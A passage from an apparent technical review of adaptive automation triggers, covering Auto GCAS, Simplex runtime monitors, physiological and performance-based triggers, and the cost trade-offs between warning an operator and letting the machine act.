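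According to Shapiro, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. If the system failed once in every 500 climbs, a run that long would have only about a 4% chance. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works in similar conditions, but weaker evidence about how often the system would interfere with ordinary flying, because the test pilots were flying at the ground to trigger it.

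The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft were unrelated to combat or mechanical failure. Pilots had either reacted too late to avoid the ground or been unable to react at all, so a system that waited for a request would have helped few of them.

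Shapiro describes a training flight in which a student pulled more than 8 g in a turn and lost consciousness. The student's F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, could only radio the student repeatedly to recover. With less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed. The instructor learned only after the mission, from the cockpit recording, that Auto GCAS had started the recovery. Lockheed Martin describes a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who also lost consciousness, came round during the automatic recovery and pulled harder. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an allied trainee who survived the same way. Some of these accounts may concern the same flight, so they do not show how many of the saved pilots had lost consciousness.

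The latest total is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's December report, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Some F-16s have two seats, so one recovery can save two people. The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's description gives the same figures next to a passage that refers to June 2019 as in the future, which suggests the figures are old. An older count, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

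Around 2016, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. It has already saved more than 10 lives. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The number of saves cannot confirm this, because it leaves out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

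Installation of the system began in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes that November and December after becoming disoriented, and the system saved two others within four months of the first installations. Israel is now buying it for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS...* reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

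### Runtime monitors and the Simplex design

Auto GCAS guards against a pilot's mistakes, and the same approach can guard against faults in software that nobody has been able to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this called Simplex. It pairs an unproven controller, which performs well but might fail, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control between them.

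The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the verified controller can still keep the system safe. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A cart moving at 3 metres per second, one metre from a wall, is undamaged, but if its brakes need more than two metres to stop it, a crash is already certain. The monitor repeats the following steps:

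1. It reads the current state, such as the cart's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It works out the worst state that the system could reach before the next check, whatever the unproven controller does.
3. If the verified controller could recover from that state, the unproven controller stays in charge.
4. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over at once.

Suppose the verified controller can slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed v, it needs a distance of v² ÷ 4 to stop, which is 2.25 metres at 3 metres per second. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the unproven controller can accelerate as hard as the verified one can brake. By the next check, the cart could have moved 0.31 metres closer to the wall and reached 3.2 metres per second, from which it needs 2.56 metres to stop. The monitor must switch if the wall is less than 2.87 metres away.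 The extra 0.62 metres allows for the worst the unproven controller could do before the next check, and more frequent checks would reduce it.

A predicted limit like Auto GCAS's assumes that the aircraft will stay on its present path, while this monitor allows for the worst command at every step. The monitor is therefore safer if the controller suddenly does something strange, but it will also step in more often when the controller was about to slow down anyway.

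Simplex suits controllers that learn their behaviour from data, because engineers can seldom prove what such a controller will do in every state. With Simplex, they need to verify only the monitor, the backup controller and the calculation of the recoverable region. That calculation takes one line for a cart, but for an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers may have to approximate the region, and a cautious approximation excludes some safe states. The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements of its own. If a faulty camera gives the learned controller the wrong distance to a wall, a monitor that uses the same camera will get the same wrong distance.

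*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AI software steered a modified F-16 into position to intercept a T-38 aircraft, with the help of an infrared sensor. A successful intercept is evidence that the AI can fly the task, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would take over in time if the AI failed. To test the monitor, testers would have to let the AI, or a deliberately faulty substitute, steer towards the edge of the recoverable region, and count late and needless takeovers.

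### Time-critical faults in a simulated plant

Automatic triggers suit crash avoidance because nearly everyone agrees on what to avoid and the escape is simple. Faults in an industrial plant are harder to diagnose, and a needless shutdown is expensive. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied this problem by having operators run a simulated process and deal with faults. They varied how reliable the automatic diagnosis was and how the faults developed, and compared manual fault management with an adaptive arrangement in which the automation could act. They measured how accurately operators controlled the process, how well operators avoided accidents and false shutdowns, and how much operators trusted the system and themselves.

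Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that adaptive automation triggered by critical events improved performance during severe accidents. The operators had difficulty controlling the process only while also managing a fault, but they prevented unnecessary shutdowns. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the automation must have final authority over decisions and actions when time is critical.

The finding about shutdowns limits that conclusion. If people can catch some wrong diagnoses, taking away their authority lets those errors through, which is justified only when the fault leaves no time to check. The experiment therefore supports machine authority for fast faults but provides little support for extending it to slow ones. Le Blanc and Oxstrand also found little other research on critical events as triggers, so these conclusions depend heavily on one experiment.

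Operators may not accept such an arrangement even when it works. In the 2000 experiment, the automation's reliability strongly affected people's trust in it, but not their self-confidence. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) examined trust in automation that took safety actions and allowed no human intervention. Trust held steady when the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes. People also trusted the automation less after disagreeing with it, even when it had been right.

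Real triggers are never completely reliable, so designers should expect the second result. Itoh and colleagues suggest that operators will accept this kind of automation more readily if they understand the situation it is responding to. One way to help is for the computer to announce what it is doing as it acts. Inagaki places this at level 6.5 on the scale of automation, between giving the person time to veto an action and informing them afterwards. The announcement avoids surprising the operator without delaying the action.

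### Conditions these triggers miss

Like the Aegis rules, these triggers do not depend on how busy the operator is. Someone supervising several drones may be close to exhaustion while every drone is still on a safe course, and the trigger activates only when one of them nears a limit. By then the operator may have been struggling for an hour, and an earlier transfer could have been less abrupt.

These triggers respond to what the operator does to the machine. If a pilot starts to pull up, the projected path rises and Auto GCAS does not need to activate. The braking rule likewise does not take effect if the driver is already braking. Designers can prevent many needless takeovers by including the operator's actions in a trigger, even if they leave out the operator's state.

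The second weakness is that designers have to think of a condition before they can build a trigger for it. Inagaki says the most obvious reason systems such as power plants still have operators is that nobody can foresee everything that will happen during a system's lifetime. O'Hara and Higgins likewise want people in nuclear plants to handle unforeseen events and to be the last line of defence when automation fails. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it cannot prevent a collision with another aircraft. Its developers had to build a separate system for that, and then a third that combines the two.

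A trigger can also go wrong if conditions change after the calculation it relies on. In 1994 an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse on a test flight with its autopilot set to level off at 2,000 feet. With both engines running and the aircraft climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, the autopilot calculated when to begin levelling off. Eight seconds after takeoff, the crew reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, and the autopilot changed mode at the same moment. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the climb it had calculated, and its new mode had no pitch limit. The nose reached 31.6 degrees before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to save the aircraft. The switch was between two automatic modes rather than between person and machine, but a machine takeover based on an outdated prediction could fail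 in the same way.

All of these designs depend on a safe fallback, however reliable the trigger is. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant still depended on pumps, power supplies and people. The tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling systems, and three cores melted.

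The safe action may also change from one moment to the next. Stopping is right for an aircraft just below V1, but just above V1 it may send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The safe action can also depend on what somebody else does. The collision avoidance systems on airliners coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In 2002, over southern Germany, one crew descended as instructed, but the other also descended, although its system had told it to climb, and the two aircraft collided. The first crew's descent would have worked if the second crew had climbed.

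## Triggers based on the operator's performance and physiology

A system that helps an operator before the machine nears a limit has to estimate the operator's workload or attention. It can do this indirectly by scoring their work, recording signals from their brain, heart or eyes, or predicting their workload from the tasks in front of them.

### Task performance

A performance trigger scores a job the operator is already doing and fires when the score drops too low. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested such a trigger on 16 young adults, who supervised a simulated aircraft and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. The participants identified targets the aircraft had found, restarted or rerouted the ground vehicle when it stopped, answered radio calls, and watched a map for icons that moved. People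 often miss these movements when their attention is elsewhere, so the researchers treated misses as a sign that someone needed help.

Halfway through each mission, after four icons had moved, the software calculated the share of these movements the participant had noticed. If it was below 50%, the computer took over identifying the targets for the rest of the mission. Participants also completed missions without this aid, and missions in which the aid came on halfway regardless of their score.

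| Measure | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed about a third more movements when the aid depended on their score than when everyone received it. (The paper reports a 54% gain, but a rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is 35%.) Their workload was also lower, but their answers to the questions showed no statistically significant difference.

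The trigger can explain little of this advantage, because it activated the aid in 60 of the 64 missions in which it was used (four for each of the 16 participants). In nearly every mission, then, participants received the same aid at the same moment as in the comparison condition. The results stayed the same when the researchers left out the people who had scored too well to get the aid. Although the experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, it gives little support for using scores to decide who gets it.

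A score based on four events is also rough. Someone who notices 60% of movements in the long run has about an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four, while someone who notices only 30% has about a 35% chance of noticing two or more. A longer record would be more accurate, but the operator would go on missing movements while the system collected it. Le Blanc and Oxstrand similarly object that a performance trigger usually starts a transfer only after performance has already declined.

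Operators may also dislike these triggers. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of adaptive automation, Johnson (2025) suggests that a sudden takeover can frustrate someone who feels able to recover from a small error, and that operators may worry about losing control whenever they falter. This could help explain why operators with a performance trigger in the noise experiment reported more anxiety than the others.

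Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007), in *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques*, describe performance triggers as "only as good as the ability to measure performance". Performance is hard to measure in highly automated work, because a person who mainly watches produces little behaviour to score. A reactor operator may spend an hour reading displays without touching a control, and the record of control inputs will be the same whether or not the operator has understood the displays. Designers can add a small task to score, but it will take some attention away from the real work.

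### Brain activity and the engagement index

Physiological signals are available even when the operator is doing nothing visible. Researchers have paid most attention to the EEG, which records small voltages on the scalp. In the version that Bailey and colleagues used, four electrodes over the top and back of the head pick up the signal. Software then separates it into frequencies and adds up the power in three bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta activity tends to increase with arousal, while strong theta activity often accompanies poor attention. The engagement index combines the three bands in one ratio:

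engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The factor of 20 only sets the scale, and the index is usually between 2 and 20. If an operator's theta power is 12 units, alpha 8 and beta 8, the index is 20 × 8 ÷ (8 + 12), or 8. If beta falls to 5 and the other bands stay the same, the index falls to 5.

The system averages the index over the last 20 seconds, updates the average every 2 seconds, and compares it with the operator's own baseline. In Freeman (2000), *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, the thresholds were 0.4 standard deviations above and below a baseline from a practice session. An operator with a baseline of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would have thresholds of 7.6 and 6.4.

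If this operator's index has been steady at 8 and suddenly drops to 5, each update replaces a tenth of the window and lowers the average by 0.3. The average is 6.5 after five updates and 6.2 after six, so the system responds 12 seconds after the drop. That may be soon enough for someone slowly losing interest in a display, but the diving aircraft in the earlier example had less than three seconds left. With a shorter window, the system would respond faster, but brief disturbances would affect the average more. Blinks and muscle movements also produce voltages on the scalp, so the software discards stretches of the recording with suspiciously high voltage.

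Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) chose this ratio, beta / (alpha + theta), from several candidates by using each one to switch a task between manual and automatic control. They reasoned that if an index reflects engagement, one switching rule should hold it steady and the opposite rule should make it unstable. This ratio showed the pattern most clearly, though the experiment had only six participants.

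The stabilising rule lowers the level of automation when the engagement index falls, giving the person a task to do by hand, and returns the task to the computer when the index rises. The researchers were mainly concerned with boredom, although a person who is doing badly might instead need more help. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose attention, and doing a task by hand draws them back in. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts each change in the index. With positive feedback, a person who is losing interest gets less to do and may lose still more interest.

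In *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, Freeman (1995) found that people kept a drifting marker closer to its target under negative feedback than under positive feedback. The average error was about 8% lower (11.07 versus 12.03). The experiment had 36 participants, but technical problems left performance data for only 18, and the scores cover only the periods of manual control.

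Negative feedback works only if low engagement means boredom. A driver who is falling asleep may also have a low engagement index, and the same rule would give that driver control of the car. A system that uses the index to lower automation therefore needs another way to tell whether the person can take over.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether EEG is a good basis for timing the switches. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, divided 36 people into three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. The second group received the same switches as their partners in the first, and the third received switches in random order. The people whose own EEG controlled the task made smaller tracking errors and reported less workload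 than either other group, which suggests that the timing mattered. Bailey and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in task performance between their EEG group and partners who received the same switches.

Freeman's 2000 experiment also casts some doubt on whether changes need to be timed by the EEG index. Participants watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and looked for occasional taller pairs. When a participant's index fell too low, the lines flashed 60 times a minute instead of 20, and when it rose too high, they flashed only six times a minute. Yoked participants, who each saw another participant's changes of pace, did about as well, so the changes may have kept people alert whatever their EEG showed. The experiment is only an indirect test of the index as a trigger for transfers, because the computer changed the pace of the task but never took it over.

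Some of the disagreement may come from differences in task difficulty. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which switching tasks between person and machine improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. An experiment with a moderate workload might find no benefit even if the EEG measured engagement accurately.

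The index can also mean different things in different people. Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out that physiological responses vary between operators, and from day to day in the same operator, so engineers would have to calibrate the system carefully for each one. A baseline recorded in the morning, when the operator is rested, could be misleading on a night shift. The equipment is another obstacle. Bailey and colleagues had to clean each participant's scalp with alcohol, apply gel and attach the electrodes before starting, and a control room crew would need similar preparation on every shift.

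Researchers have also used brain signals to detect overload rather than boredom. Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe a mobile system that provided automation when an EEG measure of workload was high. People performed better than under manual control, but they temporarily knew less about their situation. Automation that starts at a good moment can therefore still leave the person less prepared to take the task back.

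### Heart rate

The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and it often varies less when a person is making a mental effort. Heart-rate variability measures this variation, for instance as the standard deviation of the intervals over a few minutes. A chest strap can record it with much less preparation than an EEG needs. But exercise, heat and fear also affect the heart, so a change may be unrelated to the task's difficulty.

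Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013), in *Adaptive Function Allocation Stabilization and a Comparison of Trigger Types*, compared a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger. They combined each with several types of help, including taking over the whole task, taking over part of it, and partly transforming it. Adaptive automation improved performance on the main task by 6% on average but did not improve performance on a secondary task. The heart-rate trigger changed the division of work much more often than the performance trigger. The level of automation had not stabilized after 30 minutes.

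Lagu's related dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, reports that people made nearly 114% more errors when a heart-rate trigger prompted the computer to transform part of the task than with the other combinations of trigger and help, which did not differ significantly from one another. The heart-rate trigger did about as well as the performance trigger when the computer took over the whole task, and much worse when the computer transformed only part of it. These results do not support the general conclusion in Le Blanc and Oxstrand's review, which cites this research as evidence that heart-rate variability is the better trigger.

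The frequent switching may have contributed to the errors, because after every change people have to work out what they are now responsible for. A trigger based on a rapidly fluctuating signal therefore needs hysteresis or a minimum time between switches, even if the signal is accurate on average.

### Eye movements and driver monitoring

An operator's state is most widely measured in cars. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead on a motorway but still need the driver to watch the road. Older systems check that the driver is attentive by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which shows that they are holding the wheel but not where they are looking. Newer systems use an infrared camera facing the driver to estimate the direction of the head and eyes and how far the eyelids are open.

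Software turns images of the driver into numbers, such as the seconds since the driver last looked at the road or the share of a minute the eyes were nearly closed. European rules, which have applied to all new cars since July 2026, require a warning when the driver looks down, for example at a phone, for more than 6 seconds at lower speeds or 3.5 seconds from 50 kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels nearly 100 metres in 3.5 seconds.

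Systems that monitor a driver's attention usually start with a warning, so the driver keeps control at first. The warning has to allow for the glances at mirrors and instruments that are part of ordinary driving. A lower limit on how long the driver can look away would catch more distracted drivers, but it would also annoy more attentive ones.

Sunglasses, low sun or a hand in front of the face can hide a driver's eyes from the camera. Drivers may also look straight ahead while thinking about something else, which tracking their gaze will not reveal. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems. It rated 11 of them poor, and none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver. Its staged tests, such as covering the camera or the driver's face, can expose serious gaps, but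 they do not show how often a system misjudges drivers on ordinary roads.

### Models of workload

Designers can use a model to predict an operator's workload from the tasks, without sensors. They estimate how demanding each task is, add up the demands at each stage of a mission, and decide in advance how much automation each stage should have. For example, an airliner's automation could take on more work during an approach, when the crew has many things to do at once, and less during cruise.

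Suppose a model rates the demand of steering at 4, navigation at 3 and a radio call at 2, and the designers want to keep the person's total at 7 or below. When all three tasks happen at once, the total is 9, so the computer takes over the steering and leaves the person with 5. When the call ends, steering and navigation would total 7, so the computer gives the steering back.

This calculation assumes that switching takes no effort. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) built models of multitasking and compared them with measurements from 120 participants. Workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. If the switch in the example adds 1 to the demand, the person's real workload is 8 just after the steering comes back, although the model predicts an acceptable 7. Designers can add this extra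 workload to the model, or have the system wait until the predicted workload is well below the limit before returning the task.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand review two experiments with model-based triggers. In the first, people did better when automation increased with predicted workload than under manual control or "clumsy" automation, which helped most when there was least to do. In the second, the researchers varied how much of the mission the operators controlled by hand. Situation awareness was highest under fully manual control and lowest when the machine did most of the work, and it dropped immediately after each change in the level of automation. Neither experiment compared model-based triggers with another kind.

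Parasuraman and colleagues compared a performance trigger with one that turned the aid on halfway through for everyone. They treat the second as a model-based trigger because its designers had predicted when people would need help. The performance trigger seemed to do better, but the two triggers produced the same aid in nearly every mission, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is the better way to choose when to turn the aid on.

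Models describe the task and not the person doing it. This is their weakness, because an experienced operator after a night's sleep and a novice at the end of a long shift would get the same help at the same time. It also means that a loose electrode or a bad baseline cannot affect a model, and that operators can learn in advance when it will act.

### Combining signals

Combining triggers can make up for some of these weaknesses. Johnson mentions recent systems that switch only when performance has dropped and a separate measure shows high workload. Such a system would not switch when a relaxed operator makes a mistake, or when an operator has a high heart rate but is performing well.

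The rule for combining the signals determines whether false triggers or missed overloads become rarer. Suppose two signals each detect 80% of overloaded periods and each fire wrongly in 10% of normal periods. If their errors are independent, a trigger that requires both signals would fire wrongly in 1% of normal periods but detect only 64% of overloaded ones. A trigger that requires just one of them would detect 96% but fire wrongly in 19%. In practice the errors are seldom independent. For example, standing up can disturb the operator's EEG and raise their heart rate at the same time.

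A trigger can also combine the operator's state with events outside. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted earlier work on fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can supervise. In its simplest form,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

where the neglect time is how long a robot can safely run alone, and the interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to it. If each robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then run alone for 40, one person can supervise five. While the first robot runs alone, the person has time for four others. Later versions allow for waiting, for instance when an operator has not noticed that a robot needs help.

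Fan-out is a single figure for a whole system. The overload model instead estimates, from moment to moment, how likely the operator is to miss a particular hazard. It uses three measurements:

1. how long the operator took to look at the vehicle and hazard concerned
2. how many times the operator's eyes have settled on irrelevant objects
3. how much time is left before the vehicle reaches the hazard.

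In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) tested the model with students who each supervised five simulated drones. The students sent the drones to targets and steered them around 18 hazards, one of which moved every four seconds. The software recalculated the probability of damage every half second and flashed the hazard blue when it was high enough. The flash was only a warning, and the operator still had to change the drone's course, but a system could use the same calculation to trigger a machine takeover.

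The first experiment compared this warning with one that flashed at similar moments but on a random hazard. Drones took damage an average of 1.9 times with the accurate warning and 4.0 times with the random one. Students looked at 61% of the accurate warnings and 25% of the random ones. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that a warning should point to the right place, but it does not show whether tracking the operator's eyes is worthwhile.

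In the second experiment, half the students had the overload model, and for the others a hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, whatever the student was looking at. Damage did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 3.8 instances under the overload model and 2.7 under the simpler rule. A trigger based only on the drone's path was therefore about as effective as one that also needed an eye tracker.

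The two warnings led to different mistakes. The simpler rule gave about 41 seconds' notice on average and the overload model about 27. With the earlier warning, students more often saw the problem, turned to something else and did not come back in time. With the later one, they acted sooner after looking, but there were signs that they missed the warning more often. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that late warnings suit complex work in which people forget what they meant to do, and early warnings suit simpler work.

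The researchers also had to discard data from 14 of the 81 students in the two experiments because the eye tracker either did not record or gave unreliable readings. At that failure rate, about one in six control room operators would be working without a reliable trigger.

### Two reviews of the evidence

Le Blanc and Oxstrand found that no trigger was consistently better than the others. Nearly every kind had some evidence in its favour, mostly because researchers had compared it with manual control, which working automation will usually beat whatever switches it on. Few studies had compared one trigger with another, and many had not measured how well people could resume control after the automation failed.

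Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 reports moderate gains from adaptive automation, measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average gain (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

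A gain of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of the people without it. In Johnson's ranking of the triggers, those based on the operator's state produced the strongest gains, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects.

Johnson gives this ranking only in words, without an effect size for each trigger or the number of studies behind it. The article also doesn't identify the 35 studies, so readers cannot work out the figures themselves. Differences between tasks may explain part of the ranking, for example if researchers tended to test EEG triggers on simple tracking tasks and performance triggers on harder work with several vehicles. Experiments that test two triggers on the same task avoid this problem. In Lagu's experiment, the heart-rate trigger had no clear advantage over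 the performance trigger.

The average gains also do not show whether automatic triggers are better than operator requests. Johnson counts a system as adaptive if either the system or the user can start the switch, and compares such systems with manual control or a fixed level of automation. An experiment in which operators requested every transfer could therefore raise the average gain for "adaptive" automation.

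## Trigger errors and the choice between warning and acting

All these triggers sometimes fire when nothing is wrong and sometimes fail to fire when a person needs help. How much harm a false trigger does depends on what the system does next. A needless warning is annoying, while needless emergency braking can cause a crash. But a warning works only if the person responds in time, so designers have to weigh the accidents warnings would fail to prevent against the harm false interventions would do.

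### Omitted actions and wrong actions

A driver may omit an action that the situation requires, such as braking for a stopping car, or may be about to take a wrong action, such as moving into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan analyse these errors separately because the computer corrects an omission by adding the missing action, but to correct a wrong action it has to stop the driver from doing something they want to do.

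Wrong actions are also harder to detect. A car can measure directly whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal, but once the driver starts turning the wheel it may be too late to prevent a collision, so the computer has to infer the driver's intention. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a method that counts a truck driver's glances at the side mirror over the last 10 seconds and can detect an intended lane change a couple of seconds before the driver begins it. Drivers also check their mirrors without meaning to change lanes, so such a method will sometimes detect an intention that isn't there.

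### Why acting prevents more accidents than warning

Suppose the car ahead is braking hard and the driver behind has not reacted. Three probabilities determine whether the computer can prevent a crash:

- d, the probability that the computer recognises the danger
- n, the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking
- h, the probability that the driver heeds a warning and brakes in time.

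The computer responds only if it makes both judgements correctly. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, so the probability of a response is d × n. They also assume that automatic braking works whenever the computer applies it. A warning has to pass one more test, because the driver must heed it:

chance that acting prevents the accident = d × n

chance that a warning prevents the accident = d × n × h

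Since h cannot be greater than 1, acting always prevents at least as many accidents as warning. The two are equal only if every driver heeds the warning.

In an invented example, the computer detects 99% of dangers and 98% of cases where the driver is inactive, and drivers heed 70% of warnings. If the computer acts, it prevents 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of the accidents. If it warns the driver instead, it prevents 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.7, or about 68%.

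This comparison gives the warning and the braking the same trigger. Designers can set a warning to trigger earlier and on weaker evidence, because a false warning does less harm than false braking. The warning could then respond to dangers that a more cautious braking system would miss, and give the driver more time to react. The proof therefore shows only that acting is better than warning when both follow the same judgement at the same moment, and some warning systems may still prevent more accidents than some braking systems.

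Automatic braking can also start later than a warning, after the system has collected more data. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a late warning leaves the driver less time to understand it and react.

A car can also both warn the driver and act. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes computer simulations of adaptive cruise control in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. One version only alerted the driver, another braked if the driver did not respond to the alert within a set time, and a third alerted the driver and braked at once. The alert-only version had significantly more accidents than either of the others. The simulations assumed that drivers become less vigilant while the automation is working well, so the result depends partly on how realistic that assumption is.

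### Base rates and the cost of a false trigger

The figures of 97% and 68% apply only when there is danger, and most driving is safe. Suppose, in the same invented example, that danger arises in 1 of every 10,000 short intervals of driving. Suppose also that the computer mistakes 1 in 1,000 safe intervals for dangerous ones, and that the driver is inactive throughout. The table shows what would happen in a million intervals.

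| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Number of intervals | 100 | 999,900 |
| The computer judges the interval dangerous | 99 | 1,000 |
| It also recognises that the driver is inactive, so it triggers | 97 | 980 |

Only 97 of the 1,077 triggers, about 9%, are correct. The computer correctly classifies 99.9% of safe intervals, but there are so many safe intervals that false triggers outnumber the real dangers.

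Whether the car should brake on such a trigger depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real once the trigger has fired, M the cost of a missed danger, and F the cost of a false intervention. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because braking does harm only when there is no danger. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Braking is therefore the better choice when

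p × M > (1 − p) × F, or M ÷ F > (1 − p) ÷ p.

With p at 0.09, the right-hand side is 0.91 ÷ 0.09, or about 10. Acting is justified only if a missed danger is more than about ten times as harmful as a false intervention.

That threshold applies when the alternative to braking is doing nothing. A warning would prevent 70% of the accidents that braking could prevent, so the added benefit of braking is only the remaining 30%. If a false warning does no harm, the threshold rises to about 10 ÷ 0.3, or 34.

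A serious crash is far more than 34 times as bad as a driver's annoyance at a brief, needless stop. But suppose one needless stop in 20 led to a rear-end collision as bad as the crash the system was meant to prevent. A missed danger would then be at most 20 times as bad as the average needless stop, so acting would be better than doing nothing but worse than warning.

Better recognition of danger would hardly change these thresholds, because the computer already recognises 99% of dangers. Reducing false judgements to 1 in 10,000 would help much more. It would leave about 98 false triggers for every 97 correct ones and lower the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing from 10 to about 1.

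People who receive ten false warnings for every correct one tend to stop responding. If the share of drivers who heed a warning fell from 70% to 40%, warnings would prevent only 39% of the accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan add that no single threshold will suit all drivers, because their skills and views of risk differ, and that engineers usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing dangers.

### Missed triggers when people rely on the system

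A missed trigger can leave people worse off than if they had never had the system. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead was braking too hard for the cruise control to handle. In the next seven, they received an alert when this happened. In the eleventh, no alert came, and they responded significantly late because they had come to depend on the alerts.

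Japanese regulators had a similar concern about automatic emergency braking. They worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car performed every safety action (Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*). So manufacturers there designed the braking to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to avoid it.

Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. It operates for only a few seconds, so drivers gain no useful free time from it and would have no chance to correct it if it failed. They have more reason to rely on cruise control, which they see working every day and which frees their attention for other things. This argument is based on drivers' incentives rather than measurements of their behavior. Regulators have since become more willing to require collision avoidance. The US braking rule,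 for example, requires cars to stop without touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph.

### Hard and soft protection

If a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, the computer can warn them, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or ignore their steering (hard protection).

The calculation is similar to the one for braking. Hard protection works if the computer recognises both the intended lane change and the approaching car. Soft protection also needs the driver to give up when the wheel resists. If the computer recognises 90% of intended lane changes and 99% of dangers, hard protection prevents about 89% of the collisions. If 80% of drivers give up when they feel the resistance, soft protection prevents about 71%. (These figures are also invented.)

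A false trigger is equally likely with all three responses, but its consequences differ. A driver can ignore a false warning or steer against the resistance of a stiff wheel. Hard protection prevents the lane change, which could be serious if the driver was trying to avoid something in the road.

Inagaki and Sheridan point out that both kinds of protection have an advantage over a warning when the computer wrongly concludes that a driver wants to change lanes. A warning will annoy the driver, but a stiffened wheel may go unnoticed, because someone who isn't changing lanes has no reason to turn it.

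Soft protection can fail because the driver misunderstands it. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) reports a driving-simulator experiment which found that drivers' incorrect reasoning could make it less effective. For example, a driver who has just watched one fast car go past may not have seen another behind it. When the wheel stiffens, the driver could assume that the computer is reacting to the first car and push harder.

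### Voting between sensors

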